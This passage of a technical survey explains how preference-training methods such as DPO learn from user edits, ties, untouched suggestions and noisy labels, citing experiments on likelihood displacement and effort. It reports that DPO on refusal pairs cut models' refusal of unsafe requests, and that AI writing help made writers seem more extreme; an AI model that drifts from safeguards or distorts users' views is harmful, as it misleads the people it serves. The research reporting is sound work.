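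A developer can also ask whether acting on each version would have different results. The client would receive a different bill in the first case and the same contract request in the second. For code, software can check this automatically. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes running generated programs against unit tests, which are small checks that code gives the right output. Meta used them to filter training data, but such tests could also show whether an edit changed what a program does, though not whether a programmer preferred more readable names.

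The most direct test is to show the person both versions again and ask which they prefer, if either. This can take time and doesn't always give a clear answer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare long answers to difficult questions. Each comparison took about seven minutes on average, and the annotators agreed only moderately about which answer was better. Comparing two calendar slots would take seconds, but most users would soon tire of being asked.

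### Differences too small to notice

People can have a preference and still be unable to tell similar options apart. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, questioned the usual assumption that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone indifferent between $a$ and $b$, and between $b$ and $c$, must be indifferent between $a$ and $c$. His example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose there are 401 cups, ranging from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent at every step, but they still prefer the first cup to the last.

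A *semiorder* describes such a person with a threshold. Let $d = r(x,y') - r(x,y)$ be how much more valuable the person's version is than the suggestion. The person prefers their version if $d$ is greater than a threshold $\delta$, prefers the suggestion if $d$ is less than $-\delta$, and is indifferent otherwise.

A developer should test an edit as a whole as well as testing each change in it. A user may make twenty small changes to a stiff email, none of which they would miss on its own, and end up with a friendly one. A developer who tests only the separate changes would discard all twenty and lose a preference the user clearly has.

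Real people are not perfectly consistent near the threshold. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use two older models that combine indifference with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model. In the Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, the person perceives the gap in value with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived gap is below a threshold $\alpha$. The probabilities are

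$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(y \succ y') = \sigma(-d - \alpha),$$

and the rest is the probability of a tie. In the Davidson model, from 1970, a parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are:

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu}.$$

Chen and colleagues assume that equally good options tie half the time, which gives $\alpha = \log 3 \approx 1.10$ and $\nu = 1$. With those values, the models predict the following percentages, in the order "prefers own version / no preference / prefers the suggestion". Some rows do not add to 100 because of rounding.

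| Gap in value $d$ | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 50 / 25 |
| 1 | 73 / 0 / 27 | 48 / 42 / 11 | 39 / 47 / 14 |
| 3 | 95 / 0 / 5 | 87 / 11 / 2 | 67 / 30 / 3 |

In the earlier example, the gap between Thursday at 10 am and Tuesday at 3 pm is 1. If the user can also answer that they don't mind which, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both predict that the user will give that answer more than 40% of the time.

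The effect of discarding ties depends on the model. Under Davidson's model, the remaining choices still favour Thursday by the Bradley–Terry ratio of 2.7 to 1, so the developer loses data but still estimates the preference correctly. Under Rao–Kupper, the ratio rises to about 4.4 to 1, which overstates the user's preference.

### When a tie counts as a win

Edit-derived pairs have no label for a tie, so a user who types "15:00" out of habit appears to prefer it to "3 pm".

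The Rao–Kupper model shows the size of this error. Suppose a developer could ask the user about each pair, but then counted every tie as a win for the user's version. The share of wins would be

$$1 - \sigma(-d-\alpha) = \sigma(d+\alpha).$$

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this for a gap of $d + \alpha$. Counting ties as wins therefore adds the full threshold $\alpha$ to every gap the developer infers. With $\alpha \approx 1.10$, an indifferent user appears to prefer their own version 75% of the time, and a user who prefers the suggestion by one point appears to slightly prefer their own version.

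DPO can magnify the error. If a share $\gamma$ of the labels favours $y'$, the ideal DPO model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For a true tie, $\gamma$ should be one half and the ratio should not change. With $\gamma = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.1$ (the $\beta$ Meta used for Llama 3), the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. Training normally stops long before a model gets that far, but every step moves the model in that direction.

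Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding ties to DPO's training data. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from one model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, marking the slightly higher-scoring one as the winner. For summaries, they used an earlier DPO model to find pairs that it rated almost equally.

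Adding the tied pairs made DPO worse at all three tasks (Chinese–English translation, French–English translation and summarisation). Replacing the Bradley–Terry model inside DPO with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model, and labelling the ties as ties, produced models that did about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model.

Discarding ties also made the model worse at recognising them. On new Chinese–English pairs, a model trained with DPO on clear pairs alone recognised 87% of the clear preferences but only 33% of the ties, using the Rao–Kupper formula and $\beta = 0.1$. It strongly favoured one translation in many of the ties. Training with labelled ties and the Rao–Kupper loss raised recognition of ties to 72% but lowered recognition of clear preferences to 75%.

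These ties came from automatic scores, so someone reading the translations might sometimes have preferred one. The marked winners also had slightly higher scores, whereas a user's habits can be unrelated to quality. If many indifferent users write "15:00", their labels will all favor that format, and a model may learn to use it even for people who dislike it.

### Why both probabilities can fall

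Some pairs cause trouble even when the label is right and the difference matters. DPO rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected outputs, even if both become less likely. Suppose training cuts the probability of the chosen text to 14% of its original value and that of the rejected text to 0.7%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss falls to 0.20, lower than the 0.41 in the earlier example, where the chosen text became more likely. This result therefore counts as better under DPO, although the model is now much less likely to write what the person wanted.

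This is more likely when the two texts share most of their words. If a user changes only the eighth word of a 60-word email, the first seven words have the same probability in both versions and cancel out of the loss. The last 52 words are also the same, but they follow a different eighth word, so DPO trains the model to make them more likely after the user's word and less likely after the assistant's. The model's internal state is nearly the same in both cases, so lowering one probability tends to lower the other.

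In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen output's probability *likelihood displacement*. They credit Pal and colleagues (2024) with suggesting that one cause is pairs with a small edit distance relative to their length. Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, changes the loss to keep the chosen output's probability from falling.

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never". On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". They call the first kind of displacement catastrophic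 and the second benign.

A simplified example helps explain how "Yes" can gain. A language model stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each word, and scores a word by taking the dot product of that vector with the vector that represents the text so far. Training on the pair moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose the first number in each word's vector stands for negativity and the second for plainness, with "No" at $(1,1)$, "Never" at $(2,0)$ and "Yes" at $(-1,1)$. The direction of training is then $(-1,1)$, toward less negativity and more plainness. Moving the text's vector that way leaves the score of "No" unchanged, because $1 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 = 0$, but raises the score of "Yes" by 2 for each unit of movement. Training also adjusts the word vectors, which raises the score of "No" directly, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

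For longer texts, Razin and colleagues propose a measure of similarity called the CHES score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen and the rejected text, the score is

$$H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2 .$$

Two identical texts score zero. Texts of similar length that the model represents very differently score well below zero.

To test the measure, they took groups of 512 pairs with different scores from two public datasets and trained three models on each group. On UltraFeedback, the first dataset, the groups with higher scores always showed more displacement, but edit distance did not predict it. The edit distance result doesn't show that one-word edits are safe, because most of these pairs were separate answers to the same question and probably few were near-copies.

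The CHES score may be especially relevant to edits that shorten a text. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected text longer than the chosen one, since a longer text adds more vectors to the sum. A user who cuts three paragraphs from a draft creates this kind of pair. The user's preference may be clear, but training on the pair could still make the model less likely to produce the text they kept.

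### When the difference is beside the point

Razin and colleagues also trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model itself and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, they used a separate reward model to choose the better one. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals.

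DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the requests it had trained on from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Choosing the winner at random in pairs where both responses were of the same type gave similar results. These pairs were ties in terms of refusal, and counting them as wins did more harm than discarding them would have.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates above their starting level. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall but raised the rates less. However, filtering could remove an edit that changes "\$1,000" to "\$10,000" because the model represents the two quotes in nearly the same way. If the label is valid and important, changing how the model learns from it makes more sense than discarding it.

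### Repairs since 2024

Newer work still finds the problem. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in a small model, Pythia-410M, the chosen and rejected probabilities can both fall while the gap between them improves. Probability then accumulates on outputs the model already favoured. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on the problem and looks for losses that avoid it by design. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a separate procedure, ComPO, for pairs the model barely distinguishes.

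IPO, which Berger and colleagues used for post-edits, does not solve the problem, because it too does not depend on the level of each probability. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO. An SFT term is a more direct remedy, because it rewards the model for keeping the chosen text likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the probability of the chosen text fell little with such a term, but the paper did not test whether it would have fallen further without one.

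The same paper cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a statistical correction for the number of variants tested. That is a good reason to doubt claims that a new loss is better in general. A loss designed for near-identical pairs could still help on edit data, where such pairs are common, even if it made little difference elsewhere.

### Small edits that teach well

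There is also evidence that the two answers in a preference pair should differ as little as possible. Answers written separately differ in length, structure, tone and content, so a model can't learn from the pair which difference made one better. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this ambiguity in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They had GPT-4-turbo improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts with minimal changes, then used each revision as the chosen text and the original as the rejected one.

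They compared these pairs with others built from the same prompts. The table shows the change in points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions. The untrained model scored 41.45. Each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints.

| Chosen text | SFT | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision of the model's answer | +0.65 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| The better of two answers by the model | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
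| GPT-4-turbo's own answer, written separately | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen texts in both the first and last rows, but only the revisions helped in preference training. This supports the argument for keeping everything else the same. The revisions were useful only with the right loss, however. With ordinary DPO, they did worse than comparisons between the model's own answers.

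APO-zero, the loss that worked, gives each text its own term:

$$-\sigma\big(\beta h(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta h(x,y_l)\big).$$

The first term raises the chosen text's probability, and the second lowers the rejected text's. This makes sense when the chosen text is better than what the model would usually write. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose APO-down for a model that already writes better than the chosen texts. It lowers both probabilities, but the rejected one more. StalePO builds on the same idea.

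APO-zero's advantage depended on the test questions. On a later version of the benchmark, it gained 5.95 points with the revisions and DPO gained 5.05. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints also makes every method look better than it would in practice. The revisions were also extensive, with an average of 1,108 character insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one text of a pair into the other. In the paper's sample pair, GPT-4-turbo corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a list from two to three but also expanded most of the explanation around it.

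CH-Wang and colleagues tested smaller changes. Annotators marked the passages they disliked in 277 answers and gave reasons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that had written the answers, then rewrote one disliked passage at a time. An answer with five such passages ended up with six versions, and each rewrite became the chosen text in a pair with the version before it.

The table gives each trained model's Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses in direct comparisons. Higher is better.

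| Training data | Examples | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on the final versions | 277 | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two answers, ranked by an annotator | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and final version | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Successive versions, sampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Successive versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

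Training on all the successive versions was significantly better than training on ranked answers. It was not significantly better than training on only the first and last versions, so the study does not show that a series of small edits is better training data than one large edit. The human ratings also come from only 263 comparisons over 40 prompts.

The changes between the sampled successive versions were as small as the first edits but produced a better model. First edits always fix the earliest disliked passage, whereas the sample included changes from anywhere in the answer. In this case, the variety of the edits seems to have mattered more than their size.

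Ordinary DPO on successive versions could make the model degenerate, even though annotators had objected to every passage the model rewrote. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses, including DPO-Positive, and kept whichever did best on separate validation data. APO-down, applied after SFT on the final versions, did best for every type of revision pair. They also question whether every step is an improvement, because a half-revised answer may be inconsistent in style. The stiff email has the reverse problem, since its changes mean nothing separately but add up to something the user wants.

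### Similar in what respect?

A useful pair differs in what the developers want to teach and in little else. The evidence for and against similar pairs is partly about different kinds of similarity. The two refusals in the safety experiment could differ a lot in wording, but they were alike in the only respect the developers wanted to teach. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' pairs shared much of their wording and structure but differed in quality, which the developers wanted the model to learn.

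By that standard, "\$1,000" and "\$10,000" should make an excellent pair, while "3 pm" and "15:00" should make a poor one if the user doesn't care about notation. The experiments with successive versions suggest that even an excellent pair needs a loss that controls the two probabilities separately, an SFT term, or both. They don't show whether this is enough when only one digit changes, because the model usually rewrote whole phrases or sentences.

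### What Meta did for Llama 3

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, annotators chose between two responses from different models and rated the preferred one as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. They could then improve that response by editing it themselves or telling the model what to change. This produced three ranked responses for some prompts, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

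Meta used a pair for training only if the annotator rated the chosen response as better or significantly better, and discarded pairs of similar responses. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen2, another family of models, also avoided close comparisons by pairing the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports two changes to DPO. Meta excluded from the loss the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of messages, because including them could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. Meta suggests this happens because the tokens appear in both responses, so the loss pushes their probability both up and down. Shared words in an edited text could cause a similar conflict, although Meta excluded only the formatting tokens. Meta also added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2, which helped keep the chosen response from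 becoming less likely.

The annotators had read the response they were editing, and both versions answered the same prompt, so the edits met the conditions of visibility and comparability. But the paper describes the four-level rating only as a comparison of the chosen response with the rejected one. It mentions no rating of how much better the edited response was than the chosen one, so an annotator's minor rewording could rank above the original without anyone testing whether the difference mattered.

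## What do light edits and untouched suggestions tell us?

Improving a response was part of the job for Meta's annotators, but most people who edit an assistant's work are trying to finish something else. Each change takes time and attention, so they leave some faults uncorrected.

Let $\kappa(y,y')$ be the effort of turning the suggestion $y$ into the person's version $y'$, on the same scale as value. Someone who weighs the two edits only if

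$$r(x,y') - r(x,y) > \kappa(y,y').$$

An edit therefore shows that the person expected the improvement to outweigh the effort of making it. If they leave the suggestion alone, then $r(x,c) - r(x,y) \le \kappa(y,c)$ for every alternative $c$ in their choice set. This means that no change they thought of was worth the effort, which is a much weaker claim than saying they liked the suggestion.

Suppose an assistant drafts an email to a client, and four changes would improve it:

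| Possible change | Gain | Effort | Does the user make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the client's misspelled name | 3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Make the stiff tone friendlier | 2 | 2.5 | No, it takes too much work |
| Replace "Best regards" with "Thanks" | 0.1 | 0.2 | No, it gains too little |
| Add the new delivery date | 5 | 0.5 | No, the user doesn't think of it |

A developer who saw the one-word edit in the stored record and knew how much effort it took could conclude that the correction was worth more than 0.2 to the user, although its real value was 3. The user didn't change the tone, which shows at most that a friendlier version was worth less than 2.5 to them. They also didn't add the delivery date, but this doesn't show whether they wanted it, because they never considered adding it.

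If the email program had a button that made the tone friendlier for an effort of 0.3, the same user would press it, so the number of edits depends on the tools as well as the drafts.

### Effort makes edits stronger evidence and inaction weaker

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build this comparison into a method for training robots. A person supervises the robot and can take over at any time, with probability

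$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\big(Q_h - \hat{Q}_r - \kappa\big).$$

Here $Q_h$ is the value of the person's own action and $\hat{Q}_r$ is the average value of what they expect the robot to do. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero.

Suppose a developer thinks the person's action is equally likely to be two points better than the robot's or two points worse. If taking over is no burden to the person, the developer's confidence that the person's action is better rises from 50% to 98% after a takeover and falls to 2% after inaction. If taking over is as bad for the person as losing three points, a takeover makes the developer almost certain that the person's action is better, but inaction only lowers the developer's confidence to 46%. This is because people who find it hard to step in will usually not do so, whichever action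 is better.

In this model, the person decides whether to take over before seeing the robot's action. A takeover is therefore evidence against the action they expected, and it is evidence against the robot's actual action only if they predicted it correctly. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their method assumes accurate predictions.

The method trains the robot to learn from when people take over as well as what they do, so it also learns from periods when they don't intervene. A robot arm that couldn't fit a block through a matching hole before training succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds, each with three supervised attempts. In a study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always guessing that the person would not intervene. However, Korkmaz and Bıyık did not measure the effort. They set $\kappa$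 separately for each task, and in simulation they chose it to keep takeovers below 30% of the time.

*RLIF* (2023), which also trains robots from takeovers, tests a simpler rule in which a simulated expert steps in with a fixed probability once the gap in value passes a threshold. It cautions that real people may not behave this way, and adds an experiment with a human operator. It also points out that someone can correctly judge that a robot's action is poor without being able to do the task well. A takeover by such a person is evidence against the robot's suggestion but not for the action that replaced it, so *RLIF* treats the takeover itself as a penalty for the robot.

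The eight supervisors in *Q-OIL* tended to step in when the robot's progress had stalled, so they had probably let some unhelpful movements pass first. Korkmaz and Bıyık suggest that people may also wait for a failure they can recover from. Their model doesn't account for this waiting because it includes only the current moment.

### Why edit distance is a poor measure of dislike

Edit distance measures the effort $\kappa$ better than it measures the gain. In the email example, correcting the name changes one word and gains 3 points, while making the tone friendlier might change forty words and gain 2.

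The edit distance also leaves out every change the person decided against. Someone who thinks the whole email takes the wrong approach, but has to send it in two minutes, may send it unchanged, making the distance zero. Someone who finds the draft useless may delete it and write "Let's talk tomorrow." The distance then depends mostly on the draft's length, so a useless two-page draft appears far worse than a useless two-line one. A user who likes the draft and cares about the client may still spend half an hour polishing it.

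A draft may get few edits because it is good or because its faults are hard to fix. An isolated error is easy to correct, but a wrong tone runs through every sentence, so users may put up with it. A model trained to minimise edits could therefore learn to avoid isolated errors but keep the wrong tone.

### People keep most of what they are given

A suggestion can also influence the version that replaces it. In an effect called anchoring, people start from the text in front of them and end up with something closer to it than they would have written alone. An edit can therefore improve on the suggestion and still contain much that the person would never have chosen unprompted.

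To measure this, researchers need to know what the person would have written without help. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) collected this baseline from a sample of 1,501 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Each participant received three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's full text. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion.

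Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and less than 30% of the time for every model and type of input. Most edits were minor, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the two versions on a scale where 1 means identical. Röttger and colleagues had planned to use edit distance as a main measure, but they switched to recording whether the writer had changed anything because edits were much rarer and smaller than they expected.

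Laziness alone does not explain the low edit rate. When asked which paragraph they would use to explain their opinion to someone, writers chose the AI's version, including any edits they had made, in 63.0% of 4,503 cases, chose their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. Choosing their own would have taken no extra work, since they had already written it. Just over half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better.

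Readers, however, got a different impression of the writers. A separate group of 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. The comparison left out cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph. The AI-assisted versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. Readers' impressions also matched the writers' self-descriptions less well. Some of the effect remained even when the AI had only rewritten the writer's own paragraph.

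Most writers said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. They may not have noticed that it did, so Röttger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 669 new writers and warned some of them about this tendency before they edited. The warnings had no significant effect on how often writers edited or which version they preferred.

In a further study with 769 writers, the researchers generated several paragraphs for each request and used trained models to pick the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI's paragraph less often, in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, probably because the selected paragraphs made the writers seem less clear and confident. A developer who trained on acceptance alone would therefore favour the paragraphs that exaggerated more. When users leave a paragraph untouched,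 they accept it as a whole, including features they would object to if asked about them separately.

In a later experiment with 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions slightly more than the human-written ones. But the researchers did not test whether the AI changed the writers' own opinions. The writers also had little at stake, and Röttger and colleagues expect people to edit more when the outcome matters to them. However, these writers had worked out their views before they saw the AI's paragraph. Someone who begins with the AI's draft has no version of their own to compare it with, so anchoring may be stronger in ordinary use.

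### When overruling the system feels risky

Even when a change takes only one click, a person may avoid making it if they expect to be blamed for it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss when they go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. In this model, the recommendation affects what the person wants to do as well as what they believe.

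In an invented example, a doctor is deciding whether to order a test. A needless test counts as a loss of 1 and a missed illness as a loss of 4. If the probability of illness is $p$, the expected loss is $4p$ from skipping the test and $1-p$ from ordering it, so the doctor should order it when $p$ is above 20%.

Now suppose an algorithm recommends the test, and missing an illness against its advice adds 5 to the doctor's loss. The expected loss from skipping the test is now $9p$, so the doctor orders it whenever $p$ is above 10%. If the algorithm instead recommends no test, and ordering a needless one against its advice adds 1 to the loss, the doctor orders the test only when $p$ is above 33%. When $p$ is between 10% and 33%, the doctor follows the recommendation either way, even though $p$ already reflects anything the recommendation revealed about the patient.

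Agreement in that range is weak evidence of the doctor's own judgement. Overruling the algorithm is stronger evidence than usual, because a doctor who refuses a recommended test must think the probability of illness is at most 10%, not just at most 20%.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation when it is unsure. The doctor then loses some information but goes back to the 20% threshold. The paper is theoretical and does not measure the size of these extra losses. As evidence of the effect, it cites a 2023 study by Albright, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions.

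### When following is the sensible choice

People may also accept suggestions because they think the system has information they lack. In *Deviation-Based Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2021) study how a system can learn from such users. Their main example is a navigation app that has data on current traffic but not on dangerous roads, used by local drivers who know the roads but not the traffic. The app records which route it recommended and which one the driver took, but not how the trip went.

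If a local driver ignores a route that is clear according to the app's data, the app can infer that something is wrong with the road, such as a risk of falling rocks. The app can also learn from a driver who follows its recommendation, unless it had already predicted with certainty that they would.

This stops working once the app becomes fairly accurate. Drivers then follow it even when they have mild doubts about a road, because its recommendations reflect traffic they cannot see. The app learns nothing when they follow, since it could have predicted that they would. Komiyama and Noda prove that when the app's uncertainty about the roads, $w$, is small, the probability of learning anything from the next driver is at most $e^{-C/w}$, where $C$ is a constant. If $C/w$ is 5, this limit is one in 148, and halving the uncertainty lowers it to about one in 22,000. The app keeps making its remaining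 mistakes, and the total loss to drivers grows almost in proportion to their number.

The paper's solution is to add a third message for when the app estimates that two routes are about equally good. The app tells the driver so and recommends neither. The driver then has to use their own knowledge of the roads, and their choice shows whether the app's estimate was too high or too low. With this policy, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many people use the app. In one simulation, the loss was 99% lower than when the app always recommended a route.

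These results assume that every user is a rational expert who understands how the app makes its recommendations, which is rarely true of people using a writing assistant. But the same idea could work for a calendar assistant. If it estimates that Tuesday and Thursday suit the user about equally well, it will learn more by offering both than by proposing Tuesday and waiting for a correction.

### Treating inaction as "good enough"

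DPO learns nothing from an untouched suggestion. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows how to learn from inaction without assuming that the person thought the robot's choice was best.

Their method gives each action $a$ in a state $s$ a cost $Q(s,a)$ and sets a threshold $B$. It divides a supervised drive into three parts:

| Part of the drive | What the method infers | Constraint |
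|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover, except the last steps | The robot's actions were good enough | $Q(s,a) \le B$ |
| The last steps before the takeover | The robot's actions were bad | $Q(s,a) > B$ |
| During the takeover | The person's action was better than any other | $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$ for every other $a'$ |

In the paper's experiments with a small model car, the last 15 steps before a takeover counted as bad. If the person took over after step 50, the method would label steps 1 to 35 as good enough and steps 36 to 50 as bad. Only the third constraint ranks one action against another.

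Under the editing inequality, a suggestion is "good enough" if no alternative the person considered was better by more than the effort of switching to it. The threshold therefore depends on how hard it is to edit. A user on their phone in an airport may accept a suggested call time of Tuesday at 3 pm, then move the call when they are back at their desk, where editing is easier.

Spencer and colleagues compared their method with HG-DAgger, which learns only from what the person does during takeovers. On a right-hand turn, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions from half as many steps of driving (560, against 1,120), but its steering was jerky because it had learned mostly from sudden recoveries. After the same number of training rounds, HG-DAgger scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human driver. The new method steered more smoothly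 because it also learned from the stretches without takeovers, which were examples of ordinary smooth driving.

The method depends on a supervisor who watches constantly and takes over as soon as the driving stops being good enough. The person in this experiment was told to be as consistent as possible. In simulation, the car learned little from a supervisor who rarely intervened. When the simulated supervisor judged similar situations differently, the method labelled some bad actions as good enough, and the car's performance stopped improving.

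### Confirmed, or never reviewed?

A supervisor beside a robot is at least watching it, but many of the replies a company's assistant sends to customers go unchanged because no employee looked at them.

Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*. They assume that a company can send only some of its assistant's responses to an editor, who may be a human expert or a stronger AI system. The editor either changes or confirms each response, and the responses that the company does not send stay unlabelled.

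One error rate, the confirmation rate, is the share of reviewed responses that the editor leaves unchanged. Reviewing these responses takes the company effort but produces no correction. The other, the missed-edit rate, is the share of unreviewed responses that the editor would have changed.

Suppose a company's assistant writes 1,000 replies and an editor reviews 200 of them, changing 120 and confirming 80. The confirmation rate is 40%. If the editor would also have changed 80 of the other 800, the missed-edit rate is 10%, but the company cannot see this. Its records contain 880 unchanged replies, of which the editor confirmed only 80. A developer who treats all 880 as approved mislabels the 80 unreviewed replies that the editor would have changed.

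The company can't estimate the missed-edit rate from the reviewed replies either, if it chose them because they seemed likely to be wrong. Mirrokni and colleagues show that the best use of a limited budget is to review a reply when the probability of an edit exceeds a threshold, which is higher for replies that cost more to check. To learn how many faults it is missing, the company would also need to review a random sample of the replies it would normally skip.

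Their algorithm uses the reviews it has already requested to learn which responses are likely to need editing. In tests on four sets of questions, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, it generally missed fewer edits than a language model asked to choose which answers to review. The labels came mainly from the benchmarks' known answers, along with an audit of 200 examples, rather than from people editing at work. An employee may miss errors that an answer key would reveal, for example by confirming their fiftieth customer reply of the day when they would have changed it in the morning.

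## What does a model learn from wrong labels?

An employee who confirms a faulty reply adds a wrong label to the company's records, as does a user who sends an invitation without opening a better suggestion. Many such mistakes can have little effect on what a model learns if they are unrelated, but far fewer can skew it if they all favour the same kind of text.

### When labels flip at random

Suppose every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of pointing the wrong way, whatever the texts say. If people prefer $y'$ to $y$ with probability $p$, then $y'$ wins in the data either because they preferred it and the label is right, or because they preferred $y$ and the label is wrong. The share of labels in favour of $y'$ is

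$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon .$$

With $p = 0.9$ and a flip rate of 0.2, the observed preference rate is 0.74. A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry model to this data infers a value gap of 1.05 instead of the true 2.20. The table shows how a 20% flip rate affects preferences of different strengths.

| True preference for $y'$ | True value gap | Share of labels for $y'$ | Inferred value gap |
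|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

If labels are flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon$ below one half, a model can still learn which of two options most people prefer. When a share $p$ of people prefer an option, its lead over one half shrinks from $p - \tfrac12$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$, which has the same sign. But strong preferences lose most of their strength. If 99% of people would correct a wrong price and 90% would correct a clumsy greeting, a model trained on these labels learns that the wrong price is only slightly worse than the clumsy greeting.

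Detecting the smaller lead also takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many records, or 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how such errors affect trained models. They cite earlier work in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences were wrong, with similar rates for preferences from AI systems. In their own experiments, they used a large reward model's labels in place of people's true preferences. They corrupted these labels to varying degrees, trained a smaller model on them with DPO, and counted how often the reward model scored the smaller model's output after DPO above its output before DPO.

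Below a flip rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The formula helps explain the steeper fall, because raising the flip rate from zero to 10% removes only a fifth of the lead over one half, while an increase from 40% to 50% removes all that is left. Training still helped slightly at a flip rate of 45% but did harm at 50%.

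Gao, Alon and Metzler tried three kinds of error: labels flipped at a fixed rate, mistakes that are more likely when two outputs are almost equally good, and mistakes by a labeller who misjudges each output by a random amount. At the same flip rate, all three did about the same harm. But none of them consistently favours one kind of text, so the result is weak evidence about a dataset in which every mistake favours the longer version.

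Keeping only the pairs with confident labels helped with some kinds of error. Of two common ways to prevent overfitting, keeping the model closer to the reference model brought no general improvement, and randomly switching off more of its units during training made the results significantly worse.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

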